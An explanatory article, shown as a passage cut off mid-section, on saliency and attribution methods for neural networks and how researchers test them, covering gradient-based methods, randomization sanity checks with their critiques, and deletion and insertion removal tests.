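# Do saliency maps pass benchmark tests? Evaluations of interpretability tools and the red-teaming critique

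## What a saliency map is and how its correctness can be tested

A saliency map is a set of scores, one for each part of a neural network's input, that are supposed to measure how much each part mattered to one of the network's outputs. For a photograph, the parts are usually pixels, and the scores appear as a heat map over the picture. For a sentence, the parts are words. Researchers also call these maps attribution maps, and a procedure that produces them is a saliency method or attribution method. People want the maps because nobody writes down rules for a neural network that a user could look up. The network is a long chain of arithmetic, and an automatic training procedure sets its constants, called weights, by fitting them to examples.

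Developers want saliency maps to help them find faults, and users want them to help decide whether to rely on a particular answer. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, where a map of the influential pixels could help a specialist decide borderline cases. The map is only useful for this if the marked pixels are the ones the network responded to. Researchers have built many tests of this since 2018, and the tests are hard to follow without knowing what each saliency method computes.

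### The definition

Let f be the model, x = (x₁, …, x_d) an input with d features, and c the output of interest, for example the class "greyhound". The model gives that class a score f_c(x). A saliency method is a function φ that takes the model, the input and the output and returns one number per feature:

φ(f, x, c) = (φ₁, …, φ_d)

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines attribution in nearly these terms. A map therefore describes one output on one input, and the same photograph has one map for "dog" and another for "ball". The definition does not restrict the numbers, so a procedure that never used f and only traced the outlines in the photograph would also satisfy it. For this reason, experimenters like to include a trivial comparison that a useful method should beat, such as an edge detector's output, a blank image or random noise.

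Several methods also need a baseline input x′ that represents the absence of features. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text.

### Methods that use the slope of the output

The **gradient** map goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They started from a linear model, f_c(x) = w·x + b, in which the size of the weight wᵢ is an obvious measure of how much pixel i counts. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives:

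φᵢ = ∂f_c(x)/∂xᵢ

This derivative is the rate at which the class score would change if pixel i changed slightly. Simonyan and colleagues took its absolute value and, for colour images, kept the largest value across the three colour channels. A single backward pass through the network computes all d derivatives, using backpropagation, which is also used in training.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f_c(x)/∂xᵢ. In a linear model, this product is the amount that feature i adds to the score.

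Derivatives of deep networks fluctuate sharply between neighbouring points, so gradient maps tend to look speckled. **SmoothGrad**, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in *SmoothGrad* (2017), averages the maps of N copies of the input, each with fresh random noise gₙ:

φ(x) = (1/N) Σₙ φ(x + gₙ)

Any gradient-based method can produce the maps that SmoothGrad averages. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* repeats the settings SmoothGrad's inventors recommend, which are about 50 noisy copies of the image and noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values.

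**Integrated Gradients**, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f_c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ] dα

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores add up to f_c(x) − f_c(x′), the difference between the outputs on the input and on the baseline. This property is called completeness.

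### Methods that change the backward pass

Most of the image networks discussed here contain units called ReLUs, which let positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the backward signal at every ReLU that received a negative value on the forward pass. **Guided backpropagation** comes from Springenberg and colleagues' *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as setting a unit's signal to zero if either its forward value or its backward signal is negative. A unit with forward value 1 and backward signal −0.5 would pass on −0.5 in ordinary backpropagation and 0 in the guided version. The guided maps look cleaner, but they are no longer derivatives of f. Wang and colleagues consider it a clear drawback that the rule cannot identify negative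 influences on the output.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** sends back the class score itself. Each unit j divides its share Rⱼ among the units i that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is the value of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight between i and j. The shares that reach the input form the map. A common variant adds a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by numbers near zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the formulas behind these methods, states that this variant reduces to gradient times input in a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to the weighted sums).

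**Grad-CAM**, which Selvaraju and colleagues presented in *Grad-CAM* (2016), stops the backward pass early, at the last convolutional layer. That layer consists of a stack of coarse grids A¹, A², …, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The method runs in two steps:

1. For each grid Aᵏ, average the derivatives of f_c over all grid positions. The average is the grid's weight αₖ.
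2. Compute ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ) and stretch the result to the size of the image.

The result is a blurry region with no pixel-level detail. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the region, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map to recover the detail.

### Methods that alter the input and watch the output

**Occlusion** needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The score of a patch p is the loss it causes:

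φₚ = f_c(x) − f_c(x with p covered)

In one picture of a dog with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and changed the network's top answer to "tennis ball".

**LIME** (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) switches off random subsets of the input's features, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to samples that resemble the original input. Each feature's score is its coefficient in the linear model.

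**SHAP**, from Lundberg and Lee in 2017, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present and reference values replace the others. Then

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. This is the average change in output when feature i joins, taken over every order in which the features could arrive. The exact calculation takes on the order of 2^d evaluations of the model, so practical versions for large inputs use approximations.

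### One function, several correct answers

An example is the function f(x) = min(x, 1), which has one feature, evaluated at x = 2 with baseline 0. The output rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function, written as a network with a single ReLU, 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. Integrated Gradients averages the curve's slope from 0 to 2, which is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, then multiplies that average, ½, by the distance, 2, for a score of 1. Occlusion gives f(2) − f(0) = 1, and with only one feature SHAP gives the same. SmoothGrad's score is the share of noisy copies of the input that fall below 1, so it depends on the amount of noise. The score is about 0.02 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and about 0.16 if the standard deviation is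 1.

This situation is called saturation, and Sundararajan and colleagues regard the gradient's 0 as a defect. They propose an axiom that if input and baseline differ in one feature, and their outputs also differ, that feature must receive a non-zero score. The axiom is persuasive for someone who wants to know what produced the output, but the gradient's 0 is the right answer for someone who wants to know whether a small change in x would alter the output.

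Two methods that use the same baseline can still give different scores. For f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½. Both pairs add up to the correct total of 1, and they concede that preferring one to the other seems "somewhat subjective". Changing the baseline can also change the scores. Sarpong and Commey work through f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where Integrated Gradients returns (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). Occluding each feature with a zero returns (1, 1), which adds up to twice the output.

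Wang and colleagues point out that dividing one prediction among d unknown scores has infinitely many solutions. A map can therefore be right or wrong only relative to a particular definition of "importance".

### Faithful and plausible explanations

People can still mistake a convincing saliency map for a correct one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Wang and colleagues recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a spurious feature that predicted the label in the training data but had no real connection with it. A faithful map of that classifier would mark the snow, even though a false map marking the animal's muzzle would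 look far more sensible.

Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to mistake a convincing explanation for a faithful one. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge. They also rule out asking people to rate faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need an explanation. Comparing maps with human annotations, such as boxes drawn around the object, also fails because it rewards maps that show what the model should have used, even if the model used something else.

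Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists utility, meaning whether an explanation helps a user reach a goal, alongside these two properties. Utility does not establish faithfulness either, as a thought experiment from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, but none of the highlights accurately describes what the model relied on.

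### Testing without an answer key

Saliency maps are hard to test because nobody normally has the correct explanation of a trained network's output to compare them with. Every weight can be inspected, but there is no agreed way to condense millions of arithmetic operations into one number per pixel. Molnar's chapter gives the example of a photograph of a dog beside a book. The network's top answer is "greyhound", but the Grad-CAM map highlights only the area of the book. Looking more closely at the picture can't show whether the map is wrong or the network did respond to something around the book, in which case the map is right and the network is at fault.

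Sundararajan and colleagues met the same obstacle in 2017. Every empirical test they could think of failed to separate errors caused by the altered data, the model and the method, so they turned to axioms such as completeness. Axioms narrow the choice of methods, but Wang and colleagues warn that a method may satisfy them and still produce nothing useful. Later researchers returned to experiments and have found four main ways to predict at least part of the correct answer.

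| Kind of test | What the experimenter does | What a good map should do | What the test takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization test (sanity check) | Scrambles the model's weights, or trains it on shuffled labels | Change substantially | A different model needs a different explanation |
| Removal test | Deletes the features with the highest scores | Pick features whose loss lowers the output or the accuracy a great deal | The drop comes from the lost features and not from the oddness of the damaged input |
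| Test with ground truth | Builds the data or the model so that the correct explanation is known, for instance by planting a fault | Mark the planted feature | The model really uses what the experimenter planted |
| Test with people | Gives people the map and a task, such as predicting the model's errors | Improve their performance | Better performance comes from what the map reveals about the model |

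These tests differ in the strength of the evidence they provide. A randomization test can only rule a map out. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), who devised it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reason that a map that stays the same after the model has lost everything it learned cannot help anyone debug that model, but a map that changes may still be wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues questioned the assumption behind removal tests early on, objecting that a score may fall simply because the damaged image is out-of-distribution, meaning that the network never saw anything like it in training. Tests against a known ground truth give the most direct comparison, but they require an artificial case. In one version, researchers plant a trojan, a fault that makes the model produce a chosen wrong output in response to a chosen trigger.

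Jacovi and Goldberg caution against pass-or-fail verdicts. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and for any method somebody will eventually find inputs on which the explanation does not match the model. They would rather researchers measured how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, than collected counterexamples.

### Red teaming

All four kinds of test check whether a map is correct. One can also test whether an interpretability tool, meaning any tool for understanding what a model does, helps its user find something wrong with the model. Deliberately searching a model for failures, preferably before they do harm in use, is called red teaming, after military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. A red team might look for a harmless-looking sticker that makes an image classifier mistake one object for another, or for a background that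 reliably misleads it.

Even when the correct explanation of an output is unknown, researchers can easily check a suspected failure by putting the sticker in the picture, running the model and seeing whether the answer is wrong. Stephen Casper and colleagues base a critique of the field on this, arguing that researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether they help people discover unknown failures.

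## Tests that randomize the model or its training labels

When Adebayo and colleagues applied their two randomization tests in 2018, two popular saliency methods failed badly. Later researchers agreed that a map should change with the model but disagreed about how to measure the change, and some concluded that the same methods pass.

### Scrambling the weights

Most of the published examples come from Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Adebayo and colleagues also tested small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They scrambled the networks in two ways:

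1. Cascading randomization starts at the top of the network, with the layer that produces the class scores. The experimenter replaces that layer's weights with random numbers and computes a new map for the same image, then randomizes the next layer down as well, and continues until no trained weights remain. Inception v3 took 17 steps.
2. Layer-by-layer randomization scrambles a single layer and keeps the trained weights everywhere else, which shows how much a map depends on that layer.

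After each step they compared the new map with the original one, using four measures of similarity:

- Spearman's rank correlation of the absolute scores. It ranks the pixels of each map by the size of their scores and measures how well the two rankings agree.
- The same rank correlation with the signs kept, so that a pixel with a large negative score ranks at the bottom instead of near the top.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures in small windows.
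- The correlation of histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). A HOG describes a picture by the directions in which brightness changes in each of its cells.

Identical maps score 1 on all four similarity measures. To find out what unrelated maps would score, Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and the average score on each measure was within 0.002 of zero. They did not set a threshold for passing.

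The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change, no matter how much of the network was random. In one example, a network estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. Its guided backpropagation map is almost indistinguishable from that of a copy with completely random weights.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, and Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than it sounds, because its maps stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as the maps from the two failing methods.

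Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity between the original and new maps also stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

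### Training on shuffled labels

For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 might be labeled 2, and trained a new network on them. They trained each network until it had memorized the labels of more than 95 percent of its training images, although it could only guess the labels of new ones. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

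A network trained on random labels has learned something, unlike one with random weights, but it has not learned how a picture's content relates to its label. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a CT scan. If the scan's map stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot have explained how scans and diagnoses are related.

| Method | After scrambling the weights | After shuffling the labels | Verdict in 2018 |
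|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes, though SSIM stays high | Marked regions become more disconnected | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | No change | Guided backpropagation still marks most of the digit | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Outline of the object remains, signs change | Outline of the object remains, signs change | Depends on the measure |

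### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks the places where an image's brightness changes sharply. It doesn't use the model, so it would fail both tests completely. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found them strikingly similar. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to the detector's output, and they also changed the least under randomization.

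The resemblance helps explain why people had trusted these maps. A bird's outline is a sensible feature for a bird classifier to use, so a viewer who sees it in a heat map easily takes it for the reason behind the answer "bird", even though an edge detector would produce the same outline for any classifier. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias.

They also worked out why a network might produce edges without having learned to. Their example is a network with one 3 × 3 filter w, which slides over the image. At each position (i, j) the filter produces a weighted sum (w∗x)ᵢⱼ, which passes through a ReLU, and the network adds up the results:

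l(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w∗x)ᵢⱼ)

The derivative of l at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect the pixel to units that are switched on. In a plain patch of brightness b, every unit receives the same sum, b times the total of the nine weights, so the units are all on or all off and the derivative is the same across the patch. At an edge, some neighbouring units are on and others are off, so the derivative differs. Edges can therefore appear in the map even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they derived it only for this one-layer case.

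Integrated Gradients and gradient times input produce outlines because they multiply a gradient by the input, or by its difference from the baseline. Even if the gradients are random, the product is still a noisy copy of the picture.

### Why the sign of a score matters

Suppose a picture has four pixels, and a saliency method gives them the scores (3, −2, 1, −0.5) for the trained network and (−3, 2, 1, −0.5) for a scrambled one. The absolute values are (3, 2, 1, 0.5) in both cases, so the unsigned rank correlation is 1 and the method's output appears not to depend on the model.

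With the signs kept, the ranks from lowest to highest are (4, 1, 3, 2) for the trained network and (1, 4, 3, 2) for the scrambled one. The ranks differ by 3, −3, 0 and 0. Spearman's formula for n pixels with rank differences dᵢ gives

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 18)/(4 × 15) = −0.8

The pixel that counts most strongly for the class in the trained network counts most strongly against it in the scrambled one, but the two explanations are the same under the unsigned measure.

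Before the 2018 tests took their final form, researchers disagreed about whether to compare maps with or without their signs. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), compared only absolute values and concluded that random and trained networks produce similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that this result came from how the workshop paper compared the maps. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients on MNIST fell to zero.

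They found another cause in the black background of the digits. Integrated Gradients gives a score of exactly 0 to any pixel that has the same value in the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, that covers the nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image that is black. Two maps of the same digit therefore agree on most of their pixels, whatever networks they come from. If a fraction p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other scores are positive and unrelated, the expected rank correlation in a large image is

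ρ ≈ 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This is 0.86 for p = 0.5 and 0.98 for p = 0.8. The workshop paper's correlation of nearly 1 is about what two unrelated networks would produce.

Sundararajan and Taly then left out the black pixels but kept the absolute values. The correlation dropped sharply after the output layer was randomized, then levelled off at about 0.4. They traced the remaining correlation to the multiplication by the input, since two random vectors multiplied by the same digit had an average correlation of 0.42.

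The reply covered only one method on one dataset, and Sundararajan and Taly wrote that they had not shown saliency methods to be trustworthy. The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues responded to the criticism by reporting the rank correlation with and without signs. Each side was right about a different use of the maps. A program that reads the signed scores can distinguish the trained network from the scrambled one, but a person looking at an unsigned heat map, a common way to display the scores, sees a similar outline for both.

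Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplication. On Inception, removing the multiplication cut the SSIM between the original and scrambled maps almost in half, and the outlines disappeared. They also tested BERT, a language model, on classifying the sentiment of sentences, where both versions of the map changed as soon as the top layer was randomized. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a word's score is the sum of the scores of those numbers. Positive and negative scores largely cancel, so little of the input's own pattern survives. A method's failure on photographs is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves on text.

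### Verdicts that change with the task and the model

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a trained network and a random one may have similar maps because both maps are correct. An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background, so a random network responds to the digit just as a trained one does. A good saliency method would then mark the digit for both networks, and the match can't be used to judge the method. ImageNet photographs often have the same problem, since many show a single object in the middle.

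Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding, a term for a hidden common cause that distorts a comparison. The task determines what the trained model learns and also which images the experimenter uses for the test. They therefore compare the maps separately for each task and average the differences. For an image x, with S for the saliency map, Mₜ for a model trained on task t and M′ for a random model, the effect of the model on the map is

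Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(t | x)

The original test includes only ordinary tasks in this sum. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere else than a random one:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognize which images were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. Both reached 99 percent accuracy.
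- They placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group of five classes. It reached about 77 percent accuracy.

In all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. In the published examples with two objects, it also marked the object that decided the label, as plain gradients did. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer gradients to guided backpropagation. They compared only these two methods and showed example images instead of similarity scores, but a few clear examples are enough to show that guided backpropagation doesn't always ignore the model. With the bone X-ray, however, a user still could not tell from the map whether the network had learned anything.

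*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied the tests to three detectors, networks that find and label objects in a scene, and concluded that the verdict depends more on the model than on the saliency method. The researchers rated the change in the maps by eye on 15 images, and guided backpropagation received the highest rating on EfficientDet-D0 and the lowest on Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation's special rule for them never applies and the method gives ordinary gradients. On Faster R-CNN, scrambling the weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, and the repeated pattern raised the SSIM score.

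### Random noise gets an excellent score

Yona and Greenfeld had doubted the choice of tasks. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) questioned the scoring, because it disagreed with a removal test. They blurred the 30 patches that each map ranked highest, one after another, and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The randomization test roughly reversed this order on the same networks.

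Part of the explanation is in the formula for SSIM. For matching patches A and B of two maps, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, the index is

SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The covariance measures whether the two patches are bright and dark in the same places. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and SSIM can be at most C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). With C₂ = 0.0009, a usual value for scores between 0 and 1, and variances of 0.05, that is less than 0.01.

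Binder and colleagues proved that a map with zero covariance does at least as well on the test as any map with a non-negative expected covariance. They proved the same for Spearman's rank correlation and for the squared difference between suitably scaled maps, so switching to one of these measures does not help. A procedure that drew fresh random numbers each time, without using the network at all, would get an almost perfect score.

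The result is especially relevant to gradient maps, because the gradients of deep ReLU networks fluctuate like noise. A gradient map may change after randomization because it depends on the weights or because it was already noisy, and the similarity score does not show which.

Different measures can also disagree about the same map. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduced a variant of LRP and tested it by randomizing the last three layers of an image classifier. The maps from before and after randomization had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of classifiers for medical images, compared one kind of map before and after full randomization. The rank correlation of the patches was negative, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The cosine similarity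 of 0.963 looks like a clear failure, but it stayed high because the maps were smooth and had no negative values. *Playing the network backward* (2026) left SSIM out of its randomization test because of the problems that Binder and colleagues found.

### What top-down randomization leaves intact

Binder and colleagues also argued that the correct explanation should often stay partly the same. In a cascading test that has reached the middle of the network, the trained lower layers φ still process the image, and only the upper layers g are random:

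f(x) = g(φ(x))

If the early layers φ don't respond to a pixel, no choice of later layers g can make the output respond to it, so a faithful map must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after g is randomized. In one experiment, Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of the image classifier VGG-16 and randomized the rest. LRP still marked the outline of a fish and the features of a face, and still gave little weight to grass and the surface of a lake. When Binder and colleagues explained the output of the twelfth layer directly, plain surfaces such as the lake were already less relevant.

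Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose a unit with random weights centred on zero receives two groups with the same number of inputs, and every signal in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, a theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that the weak group's total has at most about a 3 percent chance of matching or exceeding it. Regions that strongly activate the trained layers therefore usually still dominate the output, even though the output has changed.

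Skip connections can also preserve a network's behaviour after randomization. In ResNets, they carry a signal past a layer without applying that layer's weights. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. The LRP map hardly changed, which is correct when the network's behaviour is largely preserved.

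This argument is strongest for the early steps of the cascade and for tests of single layers. It does not explain a map that stays the same once every weight is random. It also does not imply that the network still works, because a network can lose all its ability to name objects and still respond to the same parts of the picture. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance after they randomized just one layer, whether they started at the top or at the bottom.

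Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring patches makes the images out-of-distribution, so the removal test's ranking can't be assumed correct either. Because the tests disagree, at least one of them measures something other than faithfulness. The proofs about noise and intact layers give independent reasons to distrust the randomization scores.

### Two repaired tests

A simple remedy is to start randomizing from the bottom of the network, which destroys the early processing first. When Hedström and colleagues did this, every method's maps changed more. Guided backpropagation and one version of LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected in the top-down test, now reacted. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly, though, which suggests that noise was still influencing the scores.

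Hedström and colleagues proposed two new tests to deal with it. Smooth MPRT, named after the "model parameter randomisation test", reduces the noise before comparing anything:

1. Make N copies of the image with slight random noise; Hedström and colleagues recommend 50.
2. Compute a map for each copy with the trained network and average the maps.
3. Do the same with the randomized network.
4. Measure the similarity of the two averages.

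Averaging made gradient and SmoothGrad maps look much less sensitive to the weights, while the results for guided backpropagation and one version of LRP changed little. Part of the gradient's earlier advantage therefore came from noise. But the kind of noise that averaging removes accounts for only a small part of the differences between methods, since the largest gap in SSIM shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

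Efficient MPRT does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It randomizes the whole network once and measures whether the map has become more complex. The experimenter sorts the scores of a map into B bins (100 in these experiments) and computes the entropy, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i:

ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The result of the test is the relative increase from the original map e to the map ê of the random network:

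q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

For example, if 90 percent of the original scores fall into one bin and 10 percent into another, the entropy is 0.33 with natural logarithms. If the random network's scores spread evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and q is about 3.3. An edge detector would produce the same map for both networks and score exactly 0. Fresh random noise would have nearly the same entropy for both, so it would also score close to 0 rather than get the highest score.

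Under Efficient MPRT, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing their 2018 order. The other rankings also changed considerably, and no method ranked first on every combination of network and dataset. Random maps scored lower than in the original test, as they should, but LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad each scored slightly below them in some settings.

A useful method should score better than noise, so this result suggests a problem with either those methods or the test. The test assumes that a network that has learned nothing should have a more complex map, which is not obvious for every method. Grad-CAM, for example, produces smooth regions by construction. Hedström and colleagues warn that the result may vary with the size of the objects in the pictures and the number of bins.

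They also checked how reliable the tests were. A good test should give nearly the same results after a tiny change to the image or the weights, and different results after a severe one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the repaired versions between 0.53 and 0.74. At least one repaired version usually did better than the original, but some differences were not significant. This evidence justifies only a little more confidence in the new rankings than in the old ones.

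### What a failure or a pass can justify

Passing a randomization test shows only that the saliency map changed. Random noise passes and an edge detector fails, even though neither uses the model.

A saliency method convincingly fails the test if its map stays the same after the experimenter has randomized every layer, kept the signs of the scores, and chosen a task in which a trained and a random network should respond to different things. This failure rules out using the method to find faults in that model, or for any other purpose that depends on what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues allow that the map might still contain information about the network's architecture. A similar map is much weaker evidence against the method if only the upper layers are random, or if the picture contains a single object on an empty background.

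Researchers have not agreed on how much a map must change to pass. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to detect whether randomization has any effect on the map. In Hedström and colleagues' experiments, every method's maps changed to some degree, so by that standard all the methods passed, including guided backpropagation. This supports Yona and Greenfeld's suspicion that a carefully run test may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

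Ranking saliency methods by how much their maps change after randomization would require knowing how much the correct map should change. Suppose the correct maps for a trained network and a partly randomized one have a correlation of 0.3, because the lower layers still respond to the same regions. A faithful method would then score 0.3, and a noisier method that scored 0 would rank above it. Nobody knows the right value for a real network, so a lower similarity does not show that a method is better.

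Developers can also adjust a method until it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes a small change called competition among labels, which uses the gradients for all labels instead of only the chosen one. With this change, gradient times input and LRP both passed. The change may improve the maps, but passing the tests is not enough to show that it does. Sarpong and Commey point out that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative for its intended task.

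*GeoXplain* (2026) applied cascading randomization to saliency maps for Aurora, a weather forecasting model. The maps became less similar to the originals as more of the network was randomized, and collapsed completely once the randomization reached the input layers. The paper takes this only as evidence that the maps depend on what Aurora learned, and states that passing the test does not establish their scientific validity.

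## Tests that remove the features a map marks as important

Removal tests delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how far the network's output or accuracy falls. The simplest tests do not separate the effect of losing information from the effect of damaging the picture. Retraining the network to fix this introduced new problems.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the two versions that researchers now use most. The deletion test has four steps:

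1. Rank the pixels from the highest score on the map to the lowest.
2. Replace the first batch with a neutral value, such as black, and record the probability the network gives to the class.
3. Replace the next batch, and continue until none of the picture is left.
4. Average the recorded probabilities. This is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed.

A low area is good, because it means that the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high area is good. With I for the image, I₀ for the neutral one and Mₖ for a mask that is 1 on the top k of N pixels, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the two scores as

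deletion = (1/N) Σₖ f_c(I ⊙ (1 − Mₖ) + I₀ ⊙ Mₖ)

insertion = (1/N) Σₖ f_c(I ⊙ Mₖ + I₀ ⊙ (1 − Mₖ))

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.

For example, a network assigns a probability of 0.90 to the label "goldfish" for a photograph divided into four patches. Map A ranks the patches in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and map B ranks them in reverse.

| Test and map | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average |
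|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Insertion, map A | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

Map A scores better on both tests. The scores depend only on the order of the patches, so a map that assigned nearly all the importance to patch 1 would score no better than one that ranked it first by a small margin.

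A random ranking should score about the same on insertion and deletion if both tests use the same neutral image, because in each test the network receives images that keep a random set of pixels, ranging from none to all of them. The gap between the two scores is therefore a rough measure of how much better a map does than chance.

### Lost information or a damaged picture

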